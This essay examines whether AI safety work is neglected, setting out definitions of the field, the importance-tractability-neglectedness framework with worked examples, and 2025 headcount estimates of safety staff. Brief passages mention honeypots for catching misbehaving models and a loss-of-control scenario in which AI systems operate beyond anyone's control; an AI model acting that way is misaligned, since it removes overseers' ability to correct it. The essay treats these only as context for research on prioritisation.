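# Whether AI safety is neglected, and how to compare its size with armies and government agencies

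## What it means to say that AI safety is neglected

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In technical work, researchers train models to behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities, and study their inner workings to explain their behaviour. The rest is governance, ranging from the internal rules of AI companies to liability law and international treaties. People in the field often say that civilisation neglects AI safety, and they usually support the claim with a comparison. For example, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours compares the "few thousand" people it believes work on the most important AI risks with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity that employs 3,000 to 4,000 people, and the World Health Organization, which employs over 8,000.

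The contrast is striking, but little follows from it until one says who counts as working on AI safety and what "neglected" means.

### Who works on AI safety, and against what

It is easier to give examples of AI safety work than to say exactly what counts as it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international list of research areas, groups the work under assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives more concrete examples. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human can judge an answer she could not have checked alone. Researchers also plant fake passwords or files, called honeypots, in a model's workspace to set off an alarm if the model touches them. In policy, lawyers work out when a developer should pay for the damage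 its model causes, and governments consider controls on the computing power that large models need.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare two definitions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, AI safety consists of all projects that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so research on biased algorithms counts as much as research on AI-assisted bioterrorism. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception, but they show from papers and mission statements that many people in the field work with the Catastrophic one. They care about the definition because it affects which projects get priority and which experts governments listen to. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead reserves "safety" for unintended harm. Someone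 who stops terrorists from extracting weapons advice from a chatbot would then work in security and would not be counted as working in AI safety.

Measuring the size of AI safety requires a clear definition of what to include, and a narrow and a broad definition are both useful. The narrow count includes people and money at organisations whose stated purpose is reducing severe risks from advanced AI, and in dedicated safety teams at AI companies. The broad count adds academic, corporate and government work that bears on those risks under other names, such as computer security that protects AI models from theft. Even the broad count is smaller than it would be under the Safety Conception, because a study of biased hiring software counts only if it also bears on a severe risk.

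The size of the field is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is a year of full-time work, whether done by one person or split among several part-time people. A professor who spends one day a week on AI safety counts as 0.2 FTE. These counts are less exact than they sound. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) relies on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff works on safety, and one reader replied that it probably underestimated the field's size by a lot.

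*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Systemic risks are slower changes to employment and to people's ability to make their own choices. 80,000 Hours adds the danger that a small group with a vast AI workforce could seize power.

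Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in computer security, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. From evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly describes substantial and fast-growing harm from misuse and crime, and effects on employment and education that are still emerging.

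This unevenness makes it easy to switch definitions of AI safety by accident. A writer might cite deepfake fraud to show that AI does great harm, then count only the people working on loss of control to show that hardly anyone is dealing with it. A valid comparison uses the same definition for both the risks and the workers.

### Three claims in one word

People use "neglected" for at least three claims about AI safety. The first is that the field is small in absolute terms, with few people and little money. The second, civilisational neglect, is that society as a whole spends much less on the problem than its importance and the available remedies would justify. The third is that the field has high marginal value, meaning that one more worker or dollar would do an unusual amount of good, whatever the average for those already at work.

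These claims can come apart completely. Imagine a coastal town that spends money on three hazards.

| Hazard | Staff | Yearly spending | Justified yearly spending | Harm the next $100,000 would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe footbridge | 1 | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $20,000 |
| Floods | 200 | $20 million | $60 million | Almost none |
| Contaminated water | 200 | $20 million | $20.1 million | $2 million |

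Footbridge inspection is a tiny field with one inspector, but it isn't neglected, because a second inspector would mostly repeat the first one's checks. The flood department is large, but the town should triple its budget, because a sea wall costing another $40 million a year would prevent $400 million of damage a year. A donor with $100,000 can still do almost nothing about floods unless others pay for the rest of the wall, since a short stretch keeps out no water. The waterworks is also large, and its budget is within half a per cent of what it should be, but it lacks one chemist. Hiring one would prevent harm worth twenty times the cost, and more money after that would achieve little.

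Each hazard fits exactly one of the three claims, so none of the claims implies another. In real cases they are often true together, which is why people confuse them. 80,000 Hours infers from the staff sizes of the Nature Conservancy and the World Health Organization that "each additional person working to address them can make a bigger difference". It argues separately that the stakes are enormous and that progress is possible, so its case does not rest on headcounts alone. But headcounts by themselves support only the first claim, which is also true of the footbridge. To conclude that the next worker in a small field would be valuable, one also needs a premise about how returns fall as spending rises, which the usual formula for neglectedness assumes.

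### How the claim became a dispute

In the early 2010s, so few researchers worked on the dangers of advanced AI that the field could be called neglected without a careful definition. Some of them were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with an influential part in the field's development. They also single out a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which set much of the early technical agenda. That same year, 80,000 Hours began to rank AI as the world's most pressing problem. By its own estimate, about 300 people worked on catastrophic AI risks in 2022. It now cites a 2025 count of 1,100 and puts the true figure at a few thousand.

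OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 drew a great deal of attention to AI safety, and some people began to doubt that the field was still neglected. In June 2023, Rockwell asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources, *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* (Rockwell, 2023), using "AIS" for AI safety. Rockwell had heard informed people say that the field was no longer neglected, or soon would not be, and wanted a public standard for judging this.

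Jackson Wagner set the most demanding standard. He wrote that if AI safety were not neglected, it would look like the global campaign against climate change or the US military-industrial complex. Governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Perhaps tens of thousands of people would work full-time on strategy and drafting laws, and many more would develop particular technologies. Many of the people helping would see their work as a job, not as altruism, within a vast system that exists to solve the problem. There would be backup plans, as geoengineering is for climate change, and the world would seem at least plausibly on track.

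Wagner also observed that people in conversation often use "neglected" in a different sense. When they say that AI safety is no longer neglected, they may mean only that it is no longer the best thing for everyone to work on regardless of their talents. A field can reach that point while it is still tiny compared with the effort on climate change. Someone talented at virology might be right to choose biosecurity even if the world spends far too little on AI safety. So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI safety is neglected, because one is talking about how much society should spend on it and the other about whether a friend should work on it.

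Wagner's high standard has a weakness, though, because the hundreds of billions that governments spend on climate or defence do not show that AI risk deserves the same. Replacing the world's power stations is expensive because there are so many, and an equally important problem might have cheaper remedies. His last condition, that the world be on track, also belongs to a different question. Another participant, Eli Rose, who worked on grants for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, argued that "neglectedness" should refer to the resources invested in a problem. He thought the chance of success fits better under tractability, the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Rose's usage is better, because otherwise a hopeless problem would count as neglected however much the world spent on it, and an easy one would not count even if nobody worked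 on it.

A commenter called Linch tried to put numbers on the lower standard, using work against catastrophic biological risks as the alternative. Linch considered a case where the world spends about $1 billion a year on that work, adjusted for quality, and AI safety is ten times as important and tractable taken together. Linch reckoned that once AI safety also reaches $1 billion, a generally talented person with a moderate advantage in biosecurity should work on biosecurity. At $10 billion, the two fields would be equally neglected relative to their importance and tractability. If AI safety is a hundred times as important and tractable, the thresholds rise to $10 billion and $100 billion. The arithmetic assumes that the value of another dollar falls in proportion to the dollars already there. On that assumption, a dollar for AI safety at the lower threshold would still do ten times as much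 good as a dollar for biosecurity, so the person would need more than a "moderate" advantage. Participants in the discussion guessed that the AI safety field had spent some $200 million to $300 million in 2022, well below all of these thresholds. Linch added that AI safety might be extremely neglected in absolute terms even at $10 billion a year, and that spending on biological risks would also change in the meantime.

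Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI risk for many years, cared less about thresholds than about whether attention leads to work. He wanted to see more than "a few hundred people working on the problem as such", and governments putting safety first when it conflicts with other goals, such as winning a race to build the technology. Covid-19 made him cautious because the US Congress turned down a good bill on preventing the next pandemic, even after everyone had noticed this one. When Vasco Grilo asked whether the rest of the world's efforts could really be rounded down to zero, Shulman replied that whole categories of useful activity are tried only by people who focus on the problem. This is a serious defence of the narrow count, but it is a factual claim, and each year of growth in government and corporate work is a reason to check it again.

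By October 2025, some people who had done much to build the field shared these doubts, including William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) describes AI safety as a field with its own institutions and momentum, a strong supply of trainees, and starting pay at some employers on the order of $1 million a year, including shares. MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations from people whose wealth has grown with AI companies, though not all of it for safety. He still wants people to work on AI safety, but he thinks newcomers from his movement would generally do more good in related areas that hardly anyone works on, such as protecting the welfare of AI systems or preventing the use of AI to stage a coup.

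Others still describe the field as severely short of resources. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, which began as a note for the French administration, says AI safety receives "an extremely minor share of resources in AI". This is compatible with MacAskill's view, because he is judging where the next recruit would do most good, while the French note compares safety with the whole AI industry, which has grown enormously. MacAskill also concedes that the areas he considers neglected have much less absorptive capacity, meaning that they can use fewer extra people or dollars before the quality of the work falls sharply. He expects most people who care about these areas to follow other careers for now, as happened with the risk of an AI takeover around 2014.

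### How to test the claim

Working out whether AI safety is neglected takes several steps, and each uses the result of the one before.

1. Define the field. This takes a list of the risks in question and a rule for deciding which work bears on them, fixed before anyone sees the totals.
2. Count the people and the money. The evidence is staff lists, grant databases and company disclosures, plus an estimate of how much of each person's time goes to safety. The last item is usually the weakest.
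3. Choose a comparison. An army, a health agency and a vaccine project give wildly different impressions of the same few thousand people, so the choice needs a reason, such as a similar kind of work or a similar kind of threat.
4. Correct the comparison. Most soldiers do not do research, and many agency staff process forms or run buildings. One needs a breakdown of what the other institution's people do, and the same border around both sides.
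5. Estimate how much spending the risk would justify. This requires a probability, a measure of the harm, and some idea of how far more spending would lower the risk. People differ widely on the probability alone. 80,000 Hours reports a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. With everything else equal, preventing it is worth eight times as much on the first figure as on the second.
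6. Judge what more people or money would achieve. Useful evidence includes good proposals that went unfunded, posts that stayed empty for want of candidates or of salaries, and above all what the most recent recruits have produced. The average output of the field is a poor guide, since its founders may have taken the best problems.

The first four steps can establish that the field is small. Showing civilisational neglect also requires the fifth, and anyone deciding on a career or a donation needs the sixth as well.

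## Why existing spending matters for priorities, and when it does not

Anyone who argues that the next worker in a field will do a lot of good because the field is small needs a rule for how the value of extra work changes as a field grows. Most people take this rule from a framework that compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Funders and career advisers built the framework as a shortcut for cases where nobody could say directly what another million dollars would achieve. Most disputes about the framework are about how far to trust it.

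### Where the framework comes from

In the early 2010s GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, started a project called GiveWell Labs to look for giving opportunities beyond the well-tested health charities it usually recommended. In *Strategic cause selection* (Open Philanthropy, 2012), the team guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from the causes they pick. Donors seemed to question that choice least. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2013) said the team would spend about 20 hours on each of many causes, asking what the problem was, which remedies were possible and who else was working on it. The team wanted causes where philanthropic money was unusually scarce relative to their importance and tractability. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

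According to the encyclopaedia entry *ITN framework* (2022), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quantified the framework in late 2014. His version, which multiplies three ratios, underlies 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Suppose that completely solving a health problem would add a million years of healthy life, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that spending 1% more would solve another 0.1% of it.

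| Factor | Ratio | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved | 10,000 healthy years per 1% |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources | 0.1% per 1% increase |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources ÷ extra money | 1% per $1 million |

The percentages cancel, and the product is 1,000 years of healthy life per extra $1 million. If the world already spent $1 billion a year, the same $1 million would raise spending by 0.1% and, with the other two factors unchanged, add 100 years of healthy life.

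### Logarithmic returns and the proportional rule

Whether tractability really stays unchanged as spending grows is the crux. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) works out what follows if it does. Write I for the value of solving the whole problem, R for the resources already at work on it, and T for the tractability ratio in the table. One more dollar raises resources by the fraction 1/R, so it solves T/R of the problem, and the good it does is:

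marginal value = I × T / R

As spending rises from R₀ to R, these gains add up to I × T × ln(R/R₀), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling does the same amount of good but costs twice as much as the one before. Suppose solving a problem is worth $100 billion, the field spends $100 million, and doubling that spending would solve 5% of the problem. The second $100 million then does $5 billion of good, or $50 per dollar. Solving another 5% takes a further $200 million, at $25 per dollar, and the 5% after that takes $400 million.

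Real fields might behave like this because their problems differ widely in cost and the cheapest tend to be solved first. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many disparate problems, such as a research field or a campaign for several related policies. He claimed it only over a reasonable range of spending. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $2 million, ten that cost $4 million, and so on. If researchers start with the cheapest, they will solve ten problems for $10 million, twenty for $30 million, thirty for $70 million and forty for $150 million. Each further ten requires them to slightly more than double their total spending. The example assumes that all the problems are equally valuable and that researchers can tell in advance which are cheap, but neither assumption is quite true in any field.

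When a donor divides a fixed sum among several problems with logarithmic returns, moving a dollar from a problem with a lower I × T / R to one with a higher I × T / R does more good. The best split makes this ratio equal across problems, so spending on each is proportional to its importance times its tractability. A problem with three times the importance of another and half the tractability should get one and a half times the money.

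The 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum used this rule to compare AI safety with biological risks. Under the rule, a field ten times as important and equally tractable should get ten times the money, which gives Linch's break-even point of $10 billion a year for AI safety and $1 billion for biorisk. If AI safety receives only $300 million, the next dollar there does about 33 times as much good as the next dollar for biorisk. Beyond $10 billion, the next dollar does more good in biorisk. But the rule only shows how to divide a given total. At the break-even point, the next dollar does the same good in both fields, whether that good is worth twenty times its cost or a tenth of it.

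Anyone using the rule must also decide whose spending R includes. 80,000 Hours counts only "direct effort", by people who intend to solve the problem, although it thinks most progress against ageing has probably come from biomedical research with other aims. It accounts for the other work when assessing tractability, because doubling the direct effort will solve less if outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches.

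That procedure is sound, but it is easy to misapply to AI safety, which has both a narrow and a broad count. Imagine that dedicated organisations spend $300 million on a problem, and that other people's work contributes as much as another $2.7 billion would. If doubling the full $3 billion would solve 10% of the problem, doubling the $300 million raises the total by only a tenth and solves about 1.4%. A writer who pairs the 10% with the $300 million will overestimate the value of the next dollar by a factor of ten.

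### How fast returns fall

Returns may fall faster or more slowly than the logarithmic formula assumes. If the value of the next dollar is proportional to R to the power −g, the logarithmic case is g = 1. With g = 0, returns do not fall at all, as when a charity gives the same sum to one equally poor household after another. The last column below uses the AI safety and biorisk example again, in which biorisk receives $1 billion and, at equal spending, the next dollar for AI safety would do ten times as much good.

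| g | Value of the next dollar in a field with a tenth of the spending | AI safety spending at which the two fields are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | None: AI safety stays ahead |
| 0.5 | About 3.2 times as much | $100 billion |
| 1 | 10 times as much | $10 billion |
| 2 | 100 times as much | About $3.2 billion |

The break-even point can move from $3 billion to $100 billion depending on how quickly returns are assumed to fall as spending grows, and few people who call a field neglected state that assumption. Returns can also rise with spending. At g = −0.5, the next dollar would do only about a third as much good in the smaller field as in the larger one.

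In *Against neglectedness*, Arepo (2017) complained that 80,000 Hours had built a single relationship between spending and progress into its definitions instead of estimating it for each field. Arepo proposed taking several points in a field's history, comparing progress with the money spent by then, and fitting a curve. This is good advice, but applying it to AI safety would require an agreed measure of how much of the problem had been solved by, say, 2020.

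Arepo also listed reasons why returns might fall slowly or even rise. Groundwork may have to come first, such as the randomised trials needed to find out which treatments are worth funding. New tools can create cheap opportunities in old fields. Inexpensive satellites, for example, allow a rapid response to deforestation. Donors in a crowded field may also spend their money badly. Of 76 animal charities on a list of British charities, Arepo counted four that appeared to focus on factory farming, so a sensible newcomer to animal welfare could still do a great deal of good.

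80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish, most likely logarithmically, which seems a reasonable starting guess for a broad research field. It accepts that returns may increase at very small scales, but thinks this is more likely within a single organisation than across a whole problem. MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder were later more cautious. According to *ITN framework*, they replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how existing work changes the value of additional work and allows for constant and increasing returns as well as diminishing ones.

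The animal charities are less of a counterexample than they seem. If the problem is defined as factory farming, only the four charities count, and the framework gives the right answer. But defining problems narrowly can make almost anything look neglected. A poor household that no charity has reached becomes a problem with zero spending and an unlimited score, although helping it does no more good than helping the equally poor family next door. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to beat broad ones, as malaria beats global health. The household's score is wrong because helping identical families is a case of g = 0. Existing spending matters in the way the formula implies only if a problem is broad enough to contain tasks of very different cost, so that the people who came first could take the cheap ones.

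Money and workers also need separate treatment, because more of one can raise the value of the other. A reply to Arepo suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. On that formula, if funding quadruples and the number of staff does not change, an extra worker adds twice as much to effective resources as before. How much more good the worker does again depends on g, because additional resources do less good as the total grows. With logarithmic returns the two effects cancel, so the worker's value does not change. With g = 0.5 it rises by about 40%. A large increase in donations to AI safety could therefore reduce the value of further donations without reducing the value of extra researchers.

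### Problems that pay only when finished

Work on some problems produces almost no value until it is complete, so no smooth curve fits the returns. Arepo calls these "clustered value" problems, and examples include eradicating a disease and inventing cold fusion.

When a project does no good until it is finished, the value of a gift depends on how much it raises the chance of finishing, which existing spending alone does not show. Suppose two vaccine projects each need $500 million in total and will each do $5 billion of good once finished. Donors have given the first $20 million and the second $490 million. The logarithmic formula rates the next dollar for the first project about 25 times as highly. But a donor with $10 million can finish the second, and if nobody else would have given that money, the gift does $5 billion of good. The same gift to the first project does nothing unless others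 supply the remaining $470 million. If they almost certainly won't, the small amount raised so far is a reason not to give. If other donors are certain to finish both projects, it hardly matters which one gets the $10 million, because the gift only replaces money that someone else would have given.

Usually nobody knows how much spending it will take to solve a problem. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) models this with a threshold D, where spending less than D achieves nothing and spending D solves the problem completely. Suppose D is equally likely to lie in any of the ten doublings between $10 million and about $10 billion. Raising total spending from $10 million to $20 million then gives a 10% chance of success. Raising it from about $5 billion to $10 billion gives the same chance but costs some 500 times as much. Expected returns are again logarithmic,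 even though the actual benefit will come all at once.

This defence works only while people don't know how difficult the problem is. At the start of 2020 hardly anyone had spent money on a Covid-19 vaccine, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million gave no appreciable chance of developing one and getting it to billions of people. Early money could still have been useful if it attracted more, though the larger sums were obviously coming anyway.

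Arepo's examples include research on making advanced AI friendly, on the view that any error in the AI's programming might still lead to disaster. If that is right, half a solution may be worth very little. But much other work in AI safety is useful even when incomplete. A honeypot that catches one misbehaving model does some good before anyone has a general theory of alignment, and so does a court ruling that makes a developer pay for damage. Because AI safety contains both kinds of work, its returns don't follow a single curve, and its total headcount is a poor guide to the value of joining either part.

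### Whether the total adds anything

Arepo objected more fundamentally to the formula itself. Its percentages cancel, leaving only "good done per extra dollar", so including them adds no more than multiplying and dividing by any arbitrary number. The formula also doesn't work for a problem that nobody has worked on, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. And it makes the measured size of a person's contribution depend on how much others have given. A gift of $100 after others have given $100,000 is an increase of 0.1%, but a gift of $200 after others have given $1 million is an increase of only 0.02%.

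The cancelling is harmless. It ensures that the three factors together leave nothing out, and people can sometimes estimate the parts when they can't estimate the whole. Hardly anyone can say what another $1,000 for AI safety would achieve, but it is a little easier to judge what solving the problem would be worth, what doubling the number of researchers might accomplish, and how much the field now spends.

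The problem at zero spending is mostly unimportant, because one can value the first $1 million as a whole. 80,000 Hours also assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The formula ranks the two gifts correctly if returns are logarithmic and incorrectly if they are constant, so whether this objection holds depends on the size of g.

Other critics accept the algebra but think it is often unnecessary. A donor ultimately wants to know how much good the next dollar will do, and one who has a direct estimate of that doesn't need to know total spending. The critics' example compares health care in rich and poor countries. Britain's National Health Service was willing to spend up to £20,000 (about $25,000 at the time) for one extra year of healthy life. GiveWell estimated that mosquito nets could save a child's life for about $7,500. Low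 spending on malaria may explain why nets are such a bargain, but a donor who trusts both figures should buy nets even without knowing what the world spends on the disease.

Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, adds that donors usually choose between interventions, such as distributing deworming tablets or lobbying for an immigration bill, and rarely between causes. He thinks the three factors describe problems better than they describe solutions, and would use them for a rough overview only until he could assess an intervention directly.

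Replying beneath the essay, 80,000 Hours agreed that direct estimates are better where interventions have a track record, but added that donors give to people and organisations, which may change their plans. If its first idea fails, a charity in a promising area can switch to a good alternative in the same area. A funder who stays with one cause also gains knowledge that improves later grants. This matters even more to someone choosing a career.

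The critics are right that a low spending total should not override a good estimate of what the next dollar will do. But such estimates are scarce in AI safety, because much of the field is political advocacy and original research, where 80,000 Hours says direct estimates are extremely hard to make. Where direct estimates aren't feasible, the critics suggest ranking problems by importance relative to spending, then asking whether anything else that affects their tractability, such as political opposition or the need for many parties to cooperate, is large enough to overturn the ranking.

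Arepo also found it strange that 80,000 Hours listed the US government's $8 billion a year on climate change as a reason against working on it, since no entrepreneur would avoid an industry because it was attracting a lot of money. But investment brings competitors even when it suggests that customers are coming, and many entrepreneurs avoid crowded markets. A better point in the same essay is that a few unusual people often do most of the work in solving a problem, so a person's fit with a cause can outweigh any difference in crowding. 80,000 Hours also scores personal fit, and on its scale the gap between someone actively unsuited to a field and someone who could become a world leader in it is worth as much as a hundredfold difference in spending.

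### Neglected because it is hard

A problem may receive little money because informed people have concluded that they can do little about it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts in some way for almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the task is very hard. The small number of institutes is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to work on ageing.

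Defenders of the framework reply that difficulty varies much less than spending does. Their baseline is a problem where doubling the resources would solve 10% of it. If another problem were ten times easier, a single doubling would solve it completely, and important problems that easy seldom stay unsolved for long. If it were ten times harder, solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources. An increase that large should solve at least 10% of most problems that people can solve at all. Most problems worth considering should therefore fall within about a hundredfold range of tractability. By contrast, the spending levels in 80,000 Hours' scoring table run from $100,000 to $100 billion a year, a millionfold range.

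Existing spending can settle some comparisons between problems. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming, a ratio of at least 3,000 to 1. Even if progress against factory farming were a hundred times harder, the difference in spending would still favour it by a factor of 30, before considering the importance of each problem.

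But the reply assumes roughly logarithmic returns, and it fails for problems that are impossible or that nobody knows how to approach. Lack of funding does not make teleportation research a good use of money, for example. The reply also does not settle the matter when the gap in spending is smaller. If biorisk received ten times as much money as AI safety, a difference in difficulty well within the hundredfold range could cancel AI safety's advantage. Anyone who thinks alignment is close to hopeless should therefore give little weight to a tenfold gap.

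80,000 Hours says that neglectedness is a good sign only if others are staying away for bad reasons, so it suggests asking why markets, governments and other people who want to do good have not already dealt with the problem. One bad reason is that most people don't care about those who would benefit. Someone who values future generations far more than the average person should expect to find good opportunities to help them that others have neglected.

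AI companies lose customers when their models ignore instructions, so they have a commercial reason to make models reliable. They have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders or to people not yet born. A shortage of outside researchers is therefore better evidence of an opportunity in work on preventing those harms than in work on reliability, which the companies may already be doing.

Using the framework informally can also mean counting one fact three times. If few people work on a problem, it will seem neglected. It will also seem important, because it remains unsolved, and tractable, because nobody has tried the obvious approaches. 80,000 Hours recommends the numerical version partly because the informal one can lead to double counting. The numerical definitions help only if whoever estimates the effect of doubling the field's resources doesn't also treat its small size as a separate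 point in its favour.

### When it is useful as a first screen

80,000 Hours scores each of the three factors, with two points for every tenfold difference, and adds the scores. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. By that standard, spending alone can settle a comparison only when it differs by at least a factor of a hundred. If spending on AI safety grew from $100 million to $1 billion a year, that would lower the field's score by two points, which is not enough to decide whether it is still a priority.

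According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research money, more than $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. If deaths measure importance and the two are equally tractable, the next research dollar does about 12 times as much good for tuberculosis. That justifies a closer look but not yet moving the money, because a twelvefold difference in tractability is quite possible.

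Lead poisoning was a much stronger candidate. According to Coefficient Giving, it kills more than 1.5 million people a year, but philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million on it, while diseases with similar burdens, such as malaria and tuberculosis, attracted a hundred times more. Difficulty did not seem to explain the gap. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the local authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that lead levels in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%. The low spending drew Coefficient Giving's attention to lead, and the evidence from Bangladesh gave it a reason to expect results. In 2024 it launched a fund that paid out $42 million in its first year and more than tripled philanthropic spending on the problem.

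Coefficient Giving, which began the framework, now applies it more loosely. It still finds that the first dollars in a neglected field can have an especially large effect, but over the past decade it has come to put much more weight on importance, and it says a cause "doesn't need to be neglected" for it to work there. A funder who knows a crowded field well can often find a particular gap in it. Coefficient Giving has also learned to distrust early judgements of tractability, since a problem that looks hopeless in a fund's second year may become tractable by its fifth.

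Existing spending is most useful at the start of an inquiry, when there are many problems to compare and no good estimates of what another dollar would do for each. It works best for comparing broad fields with many separate tasks, when the differences in spending are very large and there is no sign that they arise because some problems are harder to work on. This year's total can also be misleading for a field growing as fast as AI safety, because later recruits may do the work that someone joining today would have done. If they would do it three years from now, a person who joins today brings the work forward by three years. This matters a great deal if the danger would otherwise arrive before the work was done, but little if the danger is decades away.

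## Counting the people and money in AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, is the most detailed recent count of the people who work on AI safety. McAleese listed every organisation he could find and guessed how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one had in September 2025. His total was about 1,100 FTEs, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, or 400 in total. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) also gave a total of 400, revising 80,000 Hours' earlier estimate of 300.

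How far to trust these totals depends on how McAleese made his guesses and whom he left out.

### Listing the organisations

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and used data from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. For each organisation he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications, then made what he called an "intuitive guess".

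His lists contain about 115 active organisations. More than half of the technical ones have five people or fewer. About 110 of the 1,100 FTEs are at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 135 are at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

Readers who knew some of the organisations soon corrected him. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. But someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought McAleese's figure of 25 FTEs for the centre was too high, because perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with governing very powerful AI. Together, the three corrections change the combined count for these organisations from 65 to about 64.

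Mistakes about the organisations on the list can cancel out in this way, but leaving organisations out can only make the total too low. Readers thought dozens were missing. The CHAI researcher pointed to Chinese groups in particular, some of which use "AI safety" in their names.

The same researcher's more basic objection was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Someone can study alignment full-time in a university department that never uses the label. McAleese agreed and gave the example of a language-model researcher who divides her time between new alignment methods and ordinary performance tests. His method counts her as zero, although she might do half an FTE of safety work. It also counts some people at safety organisations who do other work, but the CHAI researcher expected the omissions to be larger.

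Another reader tried to estimate the size of the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 technical researchers had worked on AI safety in 2016. By 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. The reader suggested that if the 2025 count also missed people whom a later count would find, the true figure for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than the published one, or about 1,650 to 2,200 people.

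This is weak evidence, because much of the revision came from a change in the model. In 2022 McAleese assumed that organisations grew steadily from one person. In 2025 he gave each organisation its current staff for every year since it began. Google DeepMind dates from 2010, so the newer model counts 30 safety researchers there from 2010 onwards. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts DeepMind's technical safety group at three or four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016. The newer model therefore counts too many people in the early years, but that is little help in estimating how many it misses today.

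This shortcut also understates the field's growth. On McAleese's fitted curve, technical staff grow by 21% a year. His separate totals of 400 for 2022 and 1,100 for 2025 imply about 40% a year, which is probably an overestimate because he found some organisations in 2025 that he had missed before. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes growth from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, or roughly 50% a year from a very small start. If the listed organisations have kept growing at 21% to 40% a year, they will have about 1,400 to 1,700 FTEs by the end of 2026.

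Trainees also complicate the count. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's entire count, but most fellows are not in the field for the whole year. If the average fellowship lasts three months, they amount to 500 to 625 FTEs. At past growth rates, the listed organisations would add only about 230 to 440 posts a year, so most fellows would have to find work elsewhere.

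### Safety staff at AI companies

McAleese's figures for the AI companies are especially uncertain. He counted teams that work full-time on technical safety, judging their size partly from published research agendas. He estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and added 10 governance staff each for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He acknowledged that many other employees might sometimes work on safety. If 1,000 engineers at these companies spent a tenth of their time on it, they would add 100 FTEs, more than the 85 technical FTEs he counted at all three.

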